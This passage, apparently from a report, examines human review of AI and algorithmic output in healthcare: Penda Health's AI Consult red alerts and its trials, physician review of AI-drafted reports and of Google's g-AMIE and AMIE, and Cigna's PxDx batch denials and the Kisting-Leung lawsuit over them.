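Penda's own audit of 100 outputs had found nothing unsafe. If 2.5% of outputs posed a major safety concern, as the physicians judged, a sample that small would have about an 8% chance of containing none, so the physicians probably also applied a stricter standard than the audit did.

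### Green, yellow and red

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that nobody had to ask for it. In version 2, the EHR sends the visit record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, and moves to another one. The model returns a color:

- **Green** appears as a check mark and means the model found no problem.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or leave alone.
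- **Red** opens a pop-up about a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

A red alert is weaker than a hard stop, because after acknowledging it the clinician can continue with her plan unchanged.

Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first tried running the checks when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave red alerts for incomplete patient histories. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more documentation than the clinics were used to, so Penda relaxed the threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

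Even the green check mark came from testing. Without it, clinicians waited to see whether a warning was on its way.

### What happened after the click

Penda's main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits that end with a most-severe AI warning still unresolved:

left-in-red rate = visits in which the final check in any category was red ÷ all visits

The measure works because AI Consult checks the record again after each change. The color usually changes from red to yellow or green if the clinician adds a missing oxygen reading or removes an unnecessary antibiotic, but stays red if she only acknowledges the pop-up.

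A high rate of visits left in red can mean that clinicians don't see the alerts, don't read them, or read them and disagree, so the right rate is unlikely to be zero. Physicians who knew nothing about AI Consult judged the treatment to be wrong in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those left in green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%. The colors were therefore informative for both, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis. For the choice of tests, the final color had no clear relation to errors.

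From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For those without it, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, where the model checked each visit and logged its response but displayed nothing.

Shadow mode gave Penda a fair comparison, because some red alerts would clear even if no one saw them. A clinician may, for example, enter the temperature late in the normal course of her work. If Penda had looked only at clinicians who were shown alerts, it would have credited the pop-ups with those corrections.

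At the start of the rollout, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, and over the first month it was only slightly lower for clinicians who had the alerts. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians often did not heed them.

This is striking evidence against relying on a required click, but the first month was a flawed test. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that simultaneous requests had slowed the system, so feedback often arrived late. Early on, red alerts didn't appear reliably, and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements. Some of the clinicians who seemed to ignore a red alert may never have seen it. Others saw alerts but didn't realize they were important, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

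### Coaching, feedback and faster software

Engineers rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average. Penda adjusted the model's instructions to keep it from recommending tests the clinics didn't have. From March, managers and quality staff worked on how clinicians used the alerts.

Each clinic had a peer champion, a respected colleague who coached others weekly and explained how she used the tool. At training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved the patient's care. Each clinician also learned her own left-in-red rate and which tenth of her colleagues it put her in, and many were surprised by how they compared. Penda publicly recognized clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

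Some clinicians found it hardest to start writing the record during the visit. Those used to catching up later might enter a prescription after the patient had collected the drugs, too late for a warning to help. Coaches asked them to document as they went and wait for AI Consult's response before taking the next step.

After these changes, the left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed around 40% among those without. The share of visits in which the model's first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. So part of the improvement came from clinicians who avoided a red alert on the first check. Korom and colleagues see this as learning, but it could also mean that clinicians learned what to write to satisfy the software. It is hard to tell which from records alone.

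The effort helped some clinicians much more than others. For the clinician at the 10th percentile, among the best at resolving alerts, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again toward the end of the study, possibly because these clinicians were generally disengaged. Seven weeks is too short to tell whether the others would have kept up the habit after the coaching ended.

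As with override rates, pressure to lower the left-in-red rate can discourage justified rejections as well as careless ones. Penda could reduce this problem by having someone review a sample of visits left in red and exclude the justified ones from each clinician's rate.

### Fewer errors and longer visits

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians with alerts than for those without, with 95% confidence intervals.

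| Type of error | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reductions were two to three times as large in the main period, except for the choice of tests. That fits the fall in the left-in-red rate and suggests that Penda's efforts mattered. But the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the coaching began soon after the software repairs, so the study can't separate their effects.

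The ratings also depend on what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the group with alerts and 490 in the other group. A physician reading the longer note may rate the care as better when only the documentation improved. This is most likely for history-taking, which showed the largest improvement. It is less likely to explain a change in which drugs the patient got.

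UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, cautions that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The published figures do imply a high baseline, with treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

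OpenAI, which makes the model that AI Consult uses, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper, and its lead author is Penda's chief medical officer. Random assignment, blinded ratings and a candid account of the first month make the results more credible, but independent confirmation would still be valuable.

Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. At that pace, a clinician seeing patients back to back would see 3.7 an hour with the tool instead of 4.6. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, which suggests clinicians spent it responding to feedback. One clinician complained that the tool "takes much time" because it requires adequate documentation of the history and examination.

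Penda would have to use AI Consult in about 14 visits to prevent one treatment error, so preventing each error takes roughly 48 minutes of additional clinician time. The estimate is imprecise because it multiplies a median, and using the tool in those visits also prevented other types of errors. The extra time may well be worthwhile, but the clinic has to make that time available.

### Two deaths with red alerts on record

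During the 2025 study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Two of the patients died, and in both cases AI Consult had produced several red alerts.

One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The alerts recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician was in the comparison group, so the software logged the alerts without showing them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have AI Consult. The alerts recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts weren't reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw or acknowledged the alerts.

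Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths. Neither death clearly involved a clinician reading a red alert and dismissing it. The infant's death shows why a clinic needs to verify that a mandatory pop-up appears, and record when someone acknowledges it, before relying on it as a safeguard.

In three other reports, the clinician had AI Consult, but it failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of the patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A clinician who resolved every red alert could still have made that mistake.

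### A randomized trial without added enforcement

Four days after the first study ended, a new trial began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on this trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the officers to have AI Consult. They used version 2, so clinicians presumably still had to acknowledge red alerts. But the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to follow the advice, because they wanted to know how the tool performs in routine care, which included Penda's ordinary audits and performance feedback.

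The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

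The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds were lower. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the largest site, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds.

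The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious for a tool that most clinicians could ignore, in clinics where nearly all patients get better anyway. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

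A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had AI Consult, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71 for a better rating. But the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got antibiotics appropriately, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Although some of these comparisons involved few patients, they are a reason to doubt that better records always meant better treatment.

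Clinicians in the comparison group had probably learned something from AI Consult too. Version 1 had been available throughout the clinics in 2024, and some of them had probably used version 2 earlier in 2025. Any habits they kept would make the two groups more alike.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although consultations with AI Consult tended to be slightly longer. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool took more than three minutes longer than those without it. Clinicians in the trial may have put less work into answering the alerts, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

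The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### A thousand red alerts

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had triggered red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

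The figures that Agweyu and colleagues give for each response show where the unjustified decisions came from:

| What the clinician did with the advice | Cases | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Reviewers judged only 18 of the 232 outright rejections (8%) justified. In the drug-alert studies, reviewers often found most overrides appropriate because many of the alerts were irrelevant. At Penda the advice was mostly good, but clinicians still did not act on much of it. This suggests that better alerts, though worth having, don't guarantee an adequate response.

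In about two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician followed some of the advice. A clinician who orders the recommended test but keeps the unnecessary antibiotic has probably read the alert. She may have run out of time, disagreed about the antibiotic, or stopped once the most obvious problem was fixed. So 71.6% is a poor estimate of how often clinicians clicked without reading. Some apparent compliance may be coincidence, though, since clinicians resolved some problems in shadow mode without seeing an alert.

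Clinicians wrongly followed the advice in full in only 15 cases, but those cases matter for any policy that rewards compliance. A clinic that pressed everyone to clear every red alert would probably have more such errors.

The panel's judgments may be too harsh. Its physicians worked from records, while the treating clinician had examined the patient and knew what the patient could afford and which drugs were in stock. One clinician in the 2025 survey complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. The reviewers had also rated the AI's advice, which may have made departures from it look worse.

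The review also can't establish that ignoring alerts harmed patients. The panel found 716 unjustified decisions, but the entire AI Consult group had only 102 treatment failures. If the 1,000 alerts came from patients in the trial's main analysis, at least 614 of the unjustified decisions were not followed by a detected treatment failure. Many minor infections clear up even after the wrong prescription, and 14 days is too short to see most of the harm from an untreated chronic disease. The lack of a significant difference in treatment failure therefore doesn't show that the ignored advice was unimportant, or that following it would have helped.

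The two studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning did not ensure that they dealt with it, even when the warning was usually right. Under the same requirement, the left-in-red rate fell by about half once the software worked properly and people were coaching clinicians and sending them their results.

The studies don't measure how much the requirement itself adds, because both compared clinicians who had the whole tool with clinicians who had none of it. To measure that, Penda would have to show every clinician the same advice and randomly require only some of them to acknowledge it. Optional warnings can work too. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer Michigan Public interviewed, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed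 a congenital heart defect.

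## Experiments in which physicians reviewed every AI output

At Penda, clinicians could acknowledge a warning and keep their original plan, and many did. In a few experiments, physicians instead reviewed every AI output in full. These experiments give some idea of how much of the time saved by AI remains after a proper review.

### Twenty-four reports on chronic disease

Patients with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes need regular feedback on how well they keep up with their medication and home measurements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* that a physician typically needs at least 15 minutes to write a report with this feedback. They built a system in which a small language model drafts the report and a physician approves it.

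The software collects the patient's medication list and refills, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. For each topic, the draft report covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, and notes any missing data. Everything is on one page, with charts next to the sentences they support, so the physician can check, edit and approve the report without changing screens. The software also labels each case urgent, attention or stable. A missed critical task, such as a daily blood pressure check, automatically makes the case urgent.

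Three physicians each reviewed eight reports, and 14 of the 24 reports were on urgent cases. They rated every report on 12 aspects from 1 to 10, where 5 meant equal to their usual manual work. The average rating was 4.86. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor concern, which they corrected, and found no critical safety problems.

The drafts did not seem to save the physicians time. The average rating for time and effort saved was 4.79, not significantly different from 5, the score for no difference from manual work. One physician rated the drafts clearly worse than manual work (4.00), one rated them the same, and the third rated them slightly better (5.38), which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that review took about as long as writing, but they base this on the ratings, not on measured times.

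### Why a better interface did not shorten review

Zhang and colleagues call this result an "accountability paradox". The physician remains responsible for the report, so she checks all of it, even if the drafts are usually accurate. The physicians found information on the page about as easily as in their usual work, or slightly more easily (5.08), but the layout didn't reduce the number of statements they had to check.

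It helps to break the work down. A physician who writes a report has to look through the data, decide what matters and type. To review a draft in full, she has to look through the same data and make the same decisions, then read the draft and fix it. The first two steps cancel out, which leaves

time saved = typing − reading − editing

Suppose a physician spends 15 minutes on a report, ten looking and deciding and five typing. If an AI draft replaces the typing but takes three minutes to read and one to edit, it saves one minute. A draft that needed no editing would save two.

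The pilot is weak evidence for the paradox, though. The questionnaire had no question about how thoroughly the physicians had checked, so the explanation is mostly the researchers' interpretation. An unfamiliar screen or the large share of urgent cases might have slowed the physicians down. Nobody planted errors in the drafts, so the pilot can't show whether a full check would have caught them. Finding no critical problem in 24 drafts is compatible with a true rate of such problems of up to about 12%.

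Zhang and colleagues suggest selective checking as a remedy, with physicians looking less closely at the parts where the software's confidence is high. This would save time by making the review less thorough, so a hospital would first need good evidence that serious errors are rare in those parts. The researchers also suggest that the urgency labels may be more useful than the drafts, because the labels help physicians decide which patients to look at first.

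### An AI takes the history and a physician reviews it later

Google's researchers gave the AI more of the work in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text chat but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or individual advice. It then writes a note with the patient's history, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

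A primary care physician reviews the case later on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the team designed with ten physicians. It shows the transcript, the note and the message from left to right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested this with 60 scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient.

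Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The comparison is rough because the consultation times come from an earlier study, in which physicians had to type their side of the conversation. Typing is probably slower than talking. In four of the 60 g-AMIE cases, the reviewer asked for a consultation instead of approving the message. If each of those patients needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

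That is still a sizeable time saving, probably because the reviewers could read what the patient had said instead of repeating the interview. The AI wrote the adherence reports, but the physician still had to go through the data herself. Physicians can review every output and still save time if reading a record of the AI's work is much quicker than doing the work.

The reviewer depends on the AI having asked the right questions. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40% for the early-career physicians and 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. No good clinician would ask about every item on such a list, but a reviewer who needed a missing answer could get it only by requesting another consultation.

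### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers made many edits. The table shows how they handled cases from each kind of interviewer. The last row is inferred from the share of cases in which edits did not improve the diagnosis.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Plan edited for a clinically significant reason | 50% | 60% | 58.3% |
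| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

Reviewers often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. They also cut a lot from g-AMIE's notes because these were much longer than the clinicians' notes. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, attribute g-AMIE's longer review times to this wordiness.

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent physicians judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. In one case, an actor played a woman with a probable stomach ulcer. The reviewer added safety advice to the message but did not specify the acid-reducing drug, its dose, or a test for the bacterium that causes many ulcers. When humans interviewed the same patient, the resulting plans included these details.

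These results may make the reviewers look worse than they were. A good draft has more room to get worse, and the reviewers had no training in the task. The scenarios also didn't specify a clinic, so a reviewer and a rater could have pictured different settings when judging which tests were sensible. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, but thorough reading and extensive editing don't guarantee a better plan.

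The researchers interviewed seven of the reviewers, who described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and whoever handled the billing. They liked the note's familiar format but disliked getting the patient's history as one long paragraph. They also wanted to be able to call the patient, schedule tests or send an ambulance. They said they would always need to check some symptoms directly themselves.

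### Review in a working clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tried a related version of the system, AMIE, with 100 real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could tell them about possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit.

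Two clinicians were supposed to look at each patient's chat with AMIE. A supervising physician watched it live over a video call and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. Research staff emailed the transcript and a summary to the second clinician, the physician or nurse practitioner who would see the patient, because AMIE wasn't connected to the electronic health record.

The supervisors watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one. They spoke to the patient three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The clinicians who saw the patients completed surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of those they reported having no chance to review the transcript or summary beforehand.

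This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between review as a separate job and review as an extra task in a clinic day, but the comparison is imperfect. The supervisors had to be present for the chat to go ahead, but the clinic's staff did not. Slow delivery may also have caused some of the missed reviews, because research staff had to store each transcript securely before emailing it. A clinician who hadn't read the summary could still take the history herself, so skipping it did less harm than signing an unread note would.

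Some of the clinicians who did read the material complained that it arrived outside the time they normally set aside to prepare for clinic, so they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. Protected time is much less useful if the AI's output doesn't arrive in time for it.

It is unclear whether the arrangement saved time overall. Each chat occupied a physician for its full length and for a debriefing with the patient, who still had an ordinary appointment afterward. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that the study had no controlled comparison and so can't support claims about how much AMIE improves on the usual workflow. Google plans larger controlled studies. Alphabet, its parent company, funded both the Boston study and the g-AMIE experiment.

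Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, falls between live supervision and later review. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. That gives the physician a little flexibility, but someone still has to be on duty whenever patients are chatting. Under g-AMIE's approach, a clinic could collect the day's cases and schedule a physician to review them in a single block.

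### What a separate review shift would cost

A separate review shift forces the clinic to plan for the time reviews take, though it doesn't make them any quicker. If a clinic wants physicians to approve 20 adherence reports a day and each takes 15 minutes, that is five hours of work. With a separate shift, the clinic has to pay for all five hours, and a manager can see that the drafts have saved little or nothing.

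The g-AMIE figures are more favorable. A physician reviewing cases for a whole session could handle about one and a half times as many patients as she could through text consultations, even after allowing for follow-up consultations. These figures would not justify planning for three times as many, though a clinic might be tempted to. Once the AI conducts the interview, most further time savings have to come from shorter notes or less checking.

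A separate reviewer working through a queue also has no contact with the patient, only the transcript and the chart. In Boston, clinicians said that AMIE's summaries shifted their visits from collecting information to verifying it, which they could do by asking the patient. The best person to check an intake summary is therefore probably the clinician who is about to see the patient, as long as she has a few minutes to read it first. A separate review shift makes more sense for output that goes straight to patients, or for a first screening like the one Duke's nurses did for sepsis predictions.

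### A reviewer's hundredth case

None of these experiments shows how well physicians review after hours of the same work. Each physician in the adherence pilot saw eight reports. If each g-AMIE scenario had one reviewer per interview, the 20 reviewers averaged nine cases each. The seven supervisors in Boston averaged about 14 chats each, spread over several months.

Such small numbers also make rare errors almost impossible to study. If one draft in 100 contained a dangerous mistake, a physician who reviewed eight drafts would have about an 8% chance of seeing one. Google's researchers chose some harder conditions so that oversight would matter. Most cases in a real queue would be routine, which could make reviewers less watchful, as Biro and co-workers suspected.

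Reviewers would probably get faster with practice. Some of the speed would come from skill, such as knowing where in the note to look for a missing allergy, but some might come from checking less. Review times alone can't distinguish the two. A hospital could test this by planting known errors at random points in a long shift and comparing how many the reviewers catch early and late. It would have to remove the planted errors before anything reached a patient.

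Counsel Health (2025), a company with a similar review screen, says its physicians already supervise AI-assisted encounters with real patients every day. Results from full shifts there would be more informative than another simulation with a few cases per physician.

Reviewing 100 cases in one shift may not be realistic. A physician who spends 15 minutes on each adherence report can review 32 in an eight-hour day without a break. To review 100 in that time, she would have to finish each in under five minutes, a pace that none of these experiments tested.

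## An insurer whose doctors signed denials in batches

In the first two months of 2022, one doctor at Cigna, a large US health insurer, denied about 121,000 claims, or roughly 3,000 per working day. The figure comes from internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. The doctor was a medical director, a physician employed by the insurer to review claims. The pressure on her review time came from the number of claims, not from waiting patients or unfinished visit notes.

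### From two codes to a denial letter

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It works roughly like this:

1. A patient has a test or treatment, and the provider sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the procedure is on Cigna's list of accepted procedures for that diagnosis.
3. If the two match, the software can approve payment automatically.
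4. If they don't, the claim joins a queue for a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the denial electronically, often together with many others.
6. The patient gets a letter saying that the service was "not medically necessary".

The PxDx software compares two codes with a list, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though Cigna denies that it is one. It doesn't learn from data and resembles the fixed rules behind most drug alerts. But its review step is more like the review of an AI draft, because a medical director who signs a PxDx denial without reading it puts the software's decision into effect.

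ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test in a letter signed by the medical director who had signed the 121,000 denials. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor cited the patient's records and still made a poor decision, so opening the file does not guarantee a good review.

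### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to the documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total physician time is

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One person could do that in two and a half ordinary working weeks. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That averages 0.2 seconds per claim, but the average means little when one click signs a whole batch, because the doctor may not have looked at any single claim.

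At one minute per claim, reviewing the same denials would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for the two months. At five minutes, it would have taken about 75 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials is nearly as informative. Two months contain about 330 working hours, so a medical director who did nothing else could have given each of 121,000 claims about ten seconds. That may be enough to compare two codes with a coverage policy she knows well, but not to read a patient's record. This assumes the count is right. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

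### Why a full review would not have paid

Before PxDx, a nurse typically screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated in an internal presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If a conventional review cost $200, reviewing those claims that way would have cost more than denying them saved. On these figures, Cigna's savings depended on a review that took almost no time, whereas a hospital that buys an AI scribe may want careful review but fail to schedule time for it.

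The company also tracked how many PxDx cases each medical director handled and sent the directors a spreadsheet of the numbers every month. A director could improve those numbers just by signing faster. Penda Health sent its clinicians individual results too, but those measured whether the problem behind a warning had gone away.

It's unclear how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said the system was meant to stop payment for unnecessary or even harmful care, and a denial signed quickly can still be correct. After the investigation, US Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna, citing figures on prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. About 80% of the prior authorization denials that patients appealed were overturned, ProPublica reported. PxDx handles claims after treatment, and people with strong cases are probably more likely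 to appeal, so the share of all PxDx denials that were wrong could be far lower. But if 5% of 300,000 patients appealed, as Cigna expected, and 80% of them won, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, and nobody would look again at the 285,000 that weren't appealed.

### What Cigna says PxDx is for

In 2023 Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". Cigna also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment. This means they don't deny anyone care, but they can still leave the patient with the bill.

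Cigna (2025) described PxDx somewhat more broadly in its formal answer to a lawsuit over the process. It admitted using PxDx both to speed up payment for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

Cigna gives its fullest account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case. Cigna calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argues that the patients suing it, who rely on the article, misunderstand the purpose of PxDx. It says PxDx speeds up approval of covered care and picks out claims that lack the diagnosis codes its coverage policies require. According to Cigna, medical directors then look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approve the denial if they agree. Cigna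 says discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but it doesn't give its own figure. It adds that the directors can work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical literature, and that they will reverse a denial if an appeal shows the service was necessary.

Former employees said that medical directors never opened the patient's file, and Cigna's list of what the directors look at doesn't include it. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the directors examined the codes and the policy before signing. Even if they did, they were largely repeating a comparison that the software had just made. A doctor adds most when she knows something the codes leave out, such as why another doctor ordered the test.

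### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, four months after the article appeared. In the current version of the complaint, the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six patients allege that Cigna's plan documents promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director", but that PxDx made those decisions and doctors signed them in batches. They want to represent everyone in employer health plans run by Cigna whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx, as well as a separate group of Californians.

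The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. At this stage a judge generally assumes the patients' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge doesn't decide the merits, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out. Two of the three claims were under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

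| Claim | Plaintiffs who could continue |
|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under ERISA | None |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch, Abdulhussein Abbas |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Dababneh, Abbas |

The claim for unpaid benefits failed because none of the patients had identified plan terms that entitled them to the particular service. The alleged promise about who would make the decision helped the patients more than the general promise to pay for necessary care.

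Cigna argued that it had kept that promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed. He held that the plan's plain language ruled out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even if Cigna was entitled to considerable leeway in interpreting the plan.

The 1.2 seconds mattered to the unfair competition claim, which relies on a California law that lets only licensed professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that doctors who spent so little time on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. He distinguished signing off on a denial from deciding it, but he relied on facts that the patients still have to prove.

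### Who had a letter

Three of the six patients, including Kisting-Leung, lost both remaining claims because they couldn't show that PxDx had been involved in their denials. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict her statement.

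Rentsch alleges that Cigna refused to pay for injections for a herniated disk in his neck, and that a 2016 denial letter indicated that PxDx had reviewed his claim. The judge ruled that his unfair competition claim came too late because the letter had given him the relevant information years earlier. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on when he actually knew of the practice, and he says he learned about it from the ProPublica article. Cigna has since denied sending the letter, so he may yet face the problem that ended the other three patients' claims.

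### The case in late 2026

The patients chose not to revise their complaint after the ruling. Abbas left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which gives no reason. The remaining plaintiffs are Rentsch and Dababneh, whose claim, like van Terheyden's, was for a vitamin D test. Only Dababneh still has the California claim.

The trial is set for November 30, 2027. Later in August, the two sides agreed in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to move several earlier deadlines, but not the trial date. The heading of the Abbas dismissal lists the trial date as "Not Set", probably a leftover, since the later filing cites the court's scheduling order for the November date. The new deadlines still needed the judge's approval when the parties filed them. Under the proposed schedule, the patients have until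 October 29, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a class, and the deadline for most motions moves from April 26 to May 17, 2027.

Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers have questioned several of its witnesses jointly with the lawyers in a similar Connecticut case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. This evidence may settle how long the medical directors spent on each claim. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, which comes from leaked documents, and no court has yet decided whether the reviews were nominal.

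### What a hospital patient would not have

Hospitals have timestamps at least as good as Cigna's and could use their EHR logs to calculate how many seconds each physician spends per sign-off. Outsiders rarely see such figures. They saw Cigna's because reporters obtained internal records and former employees explained them.

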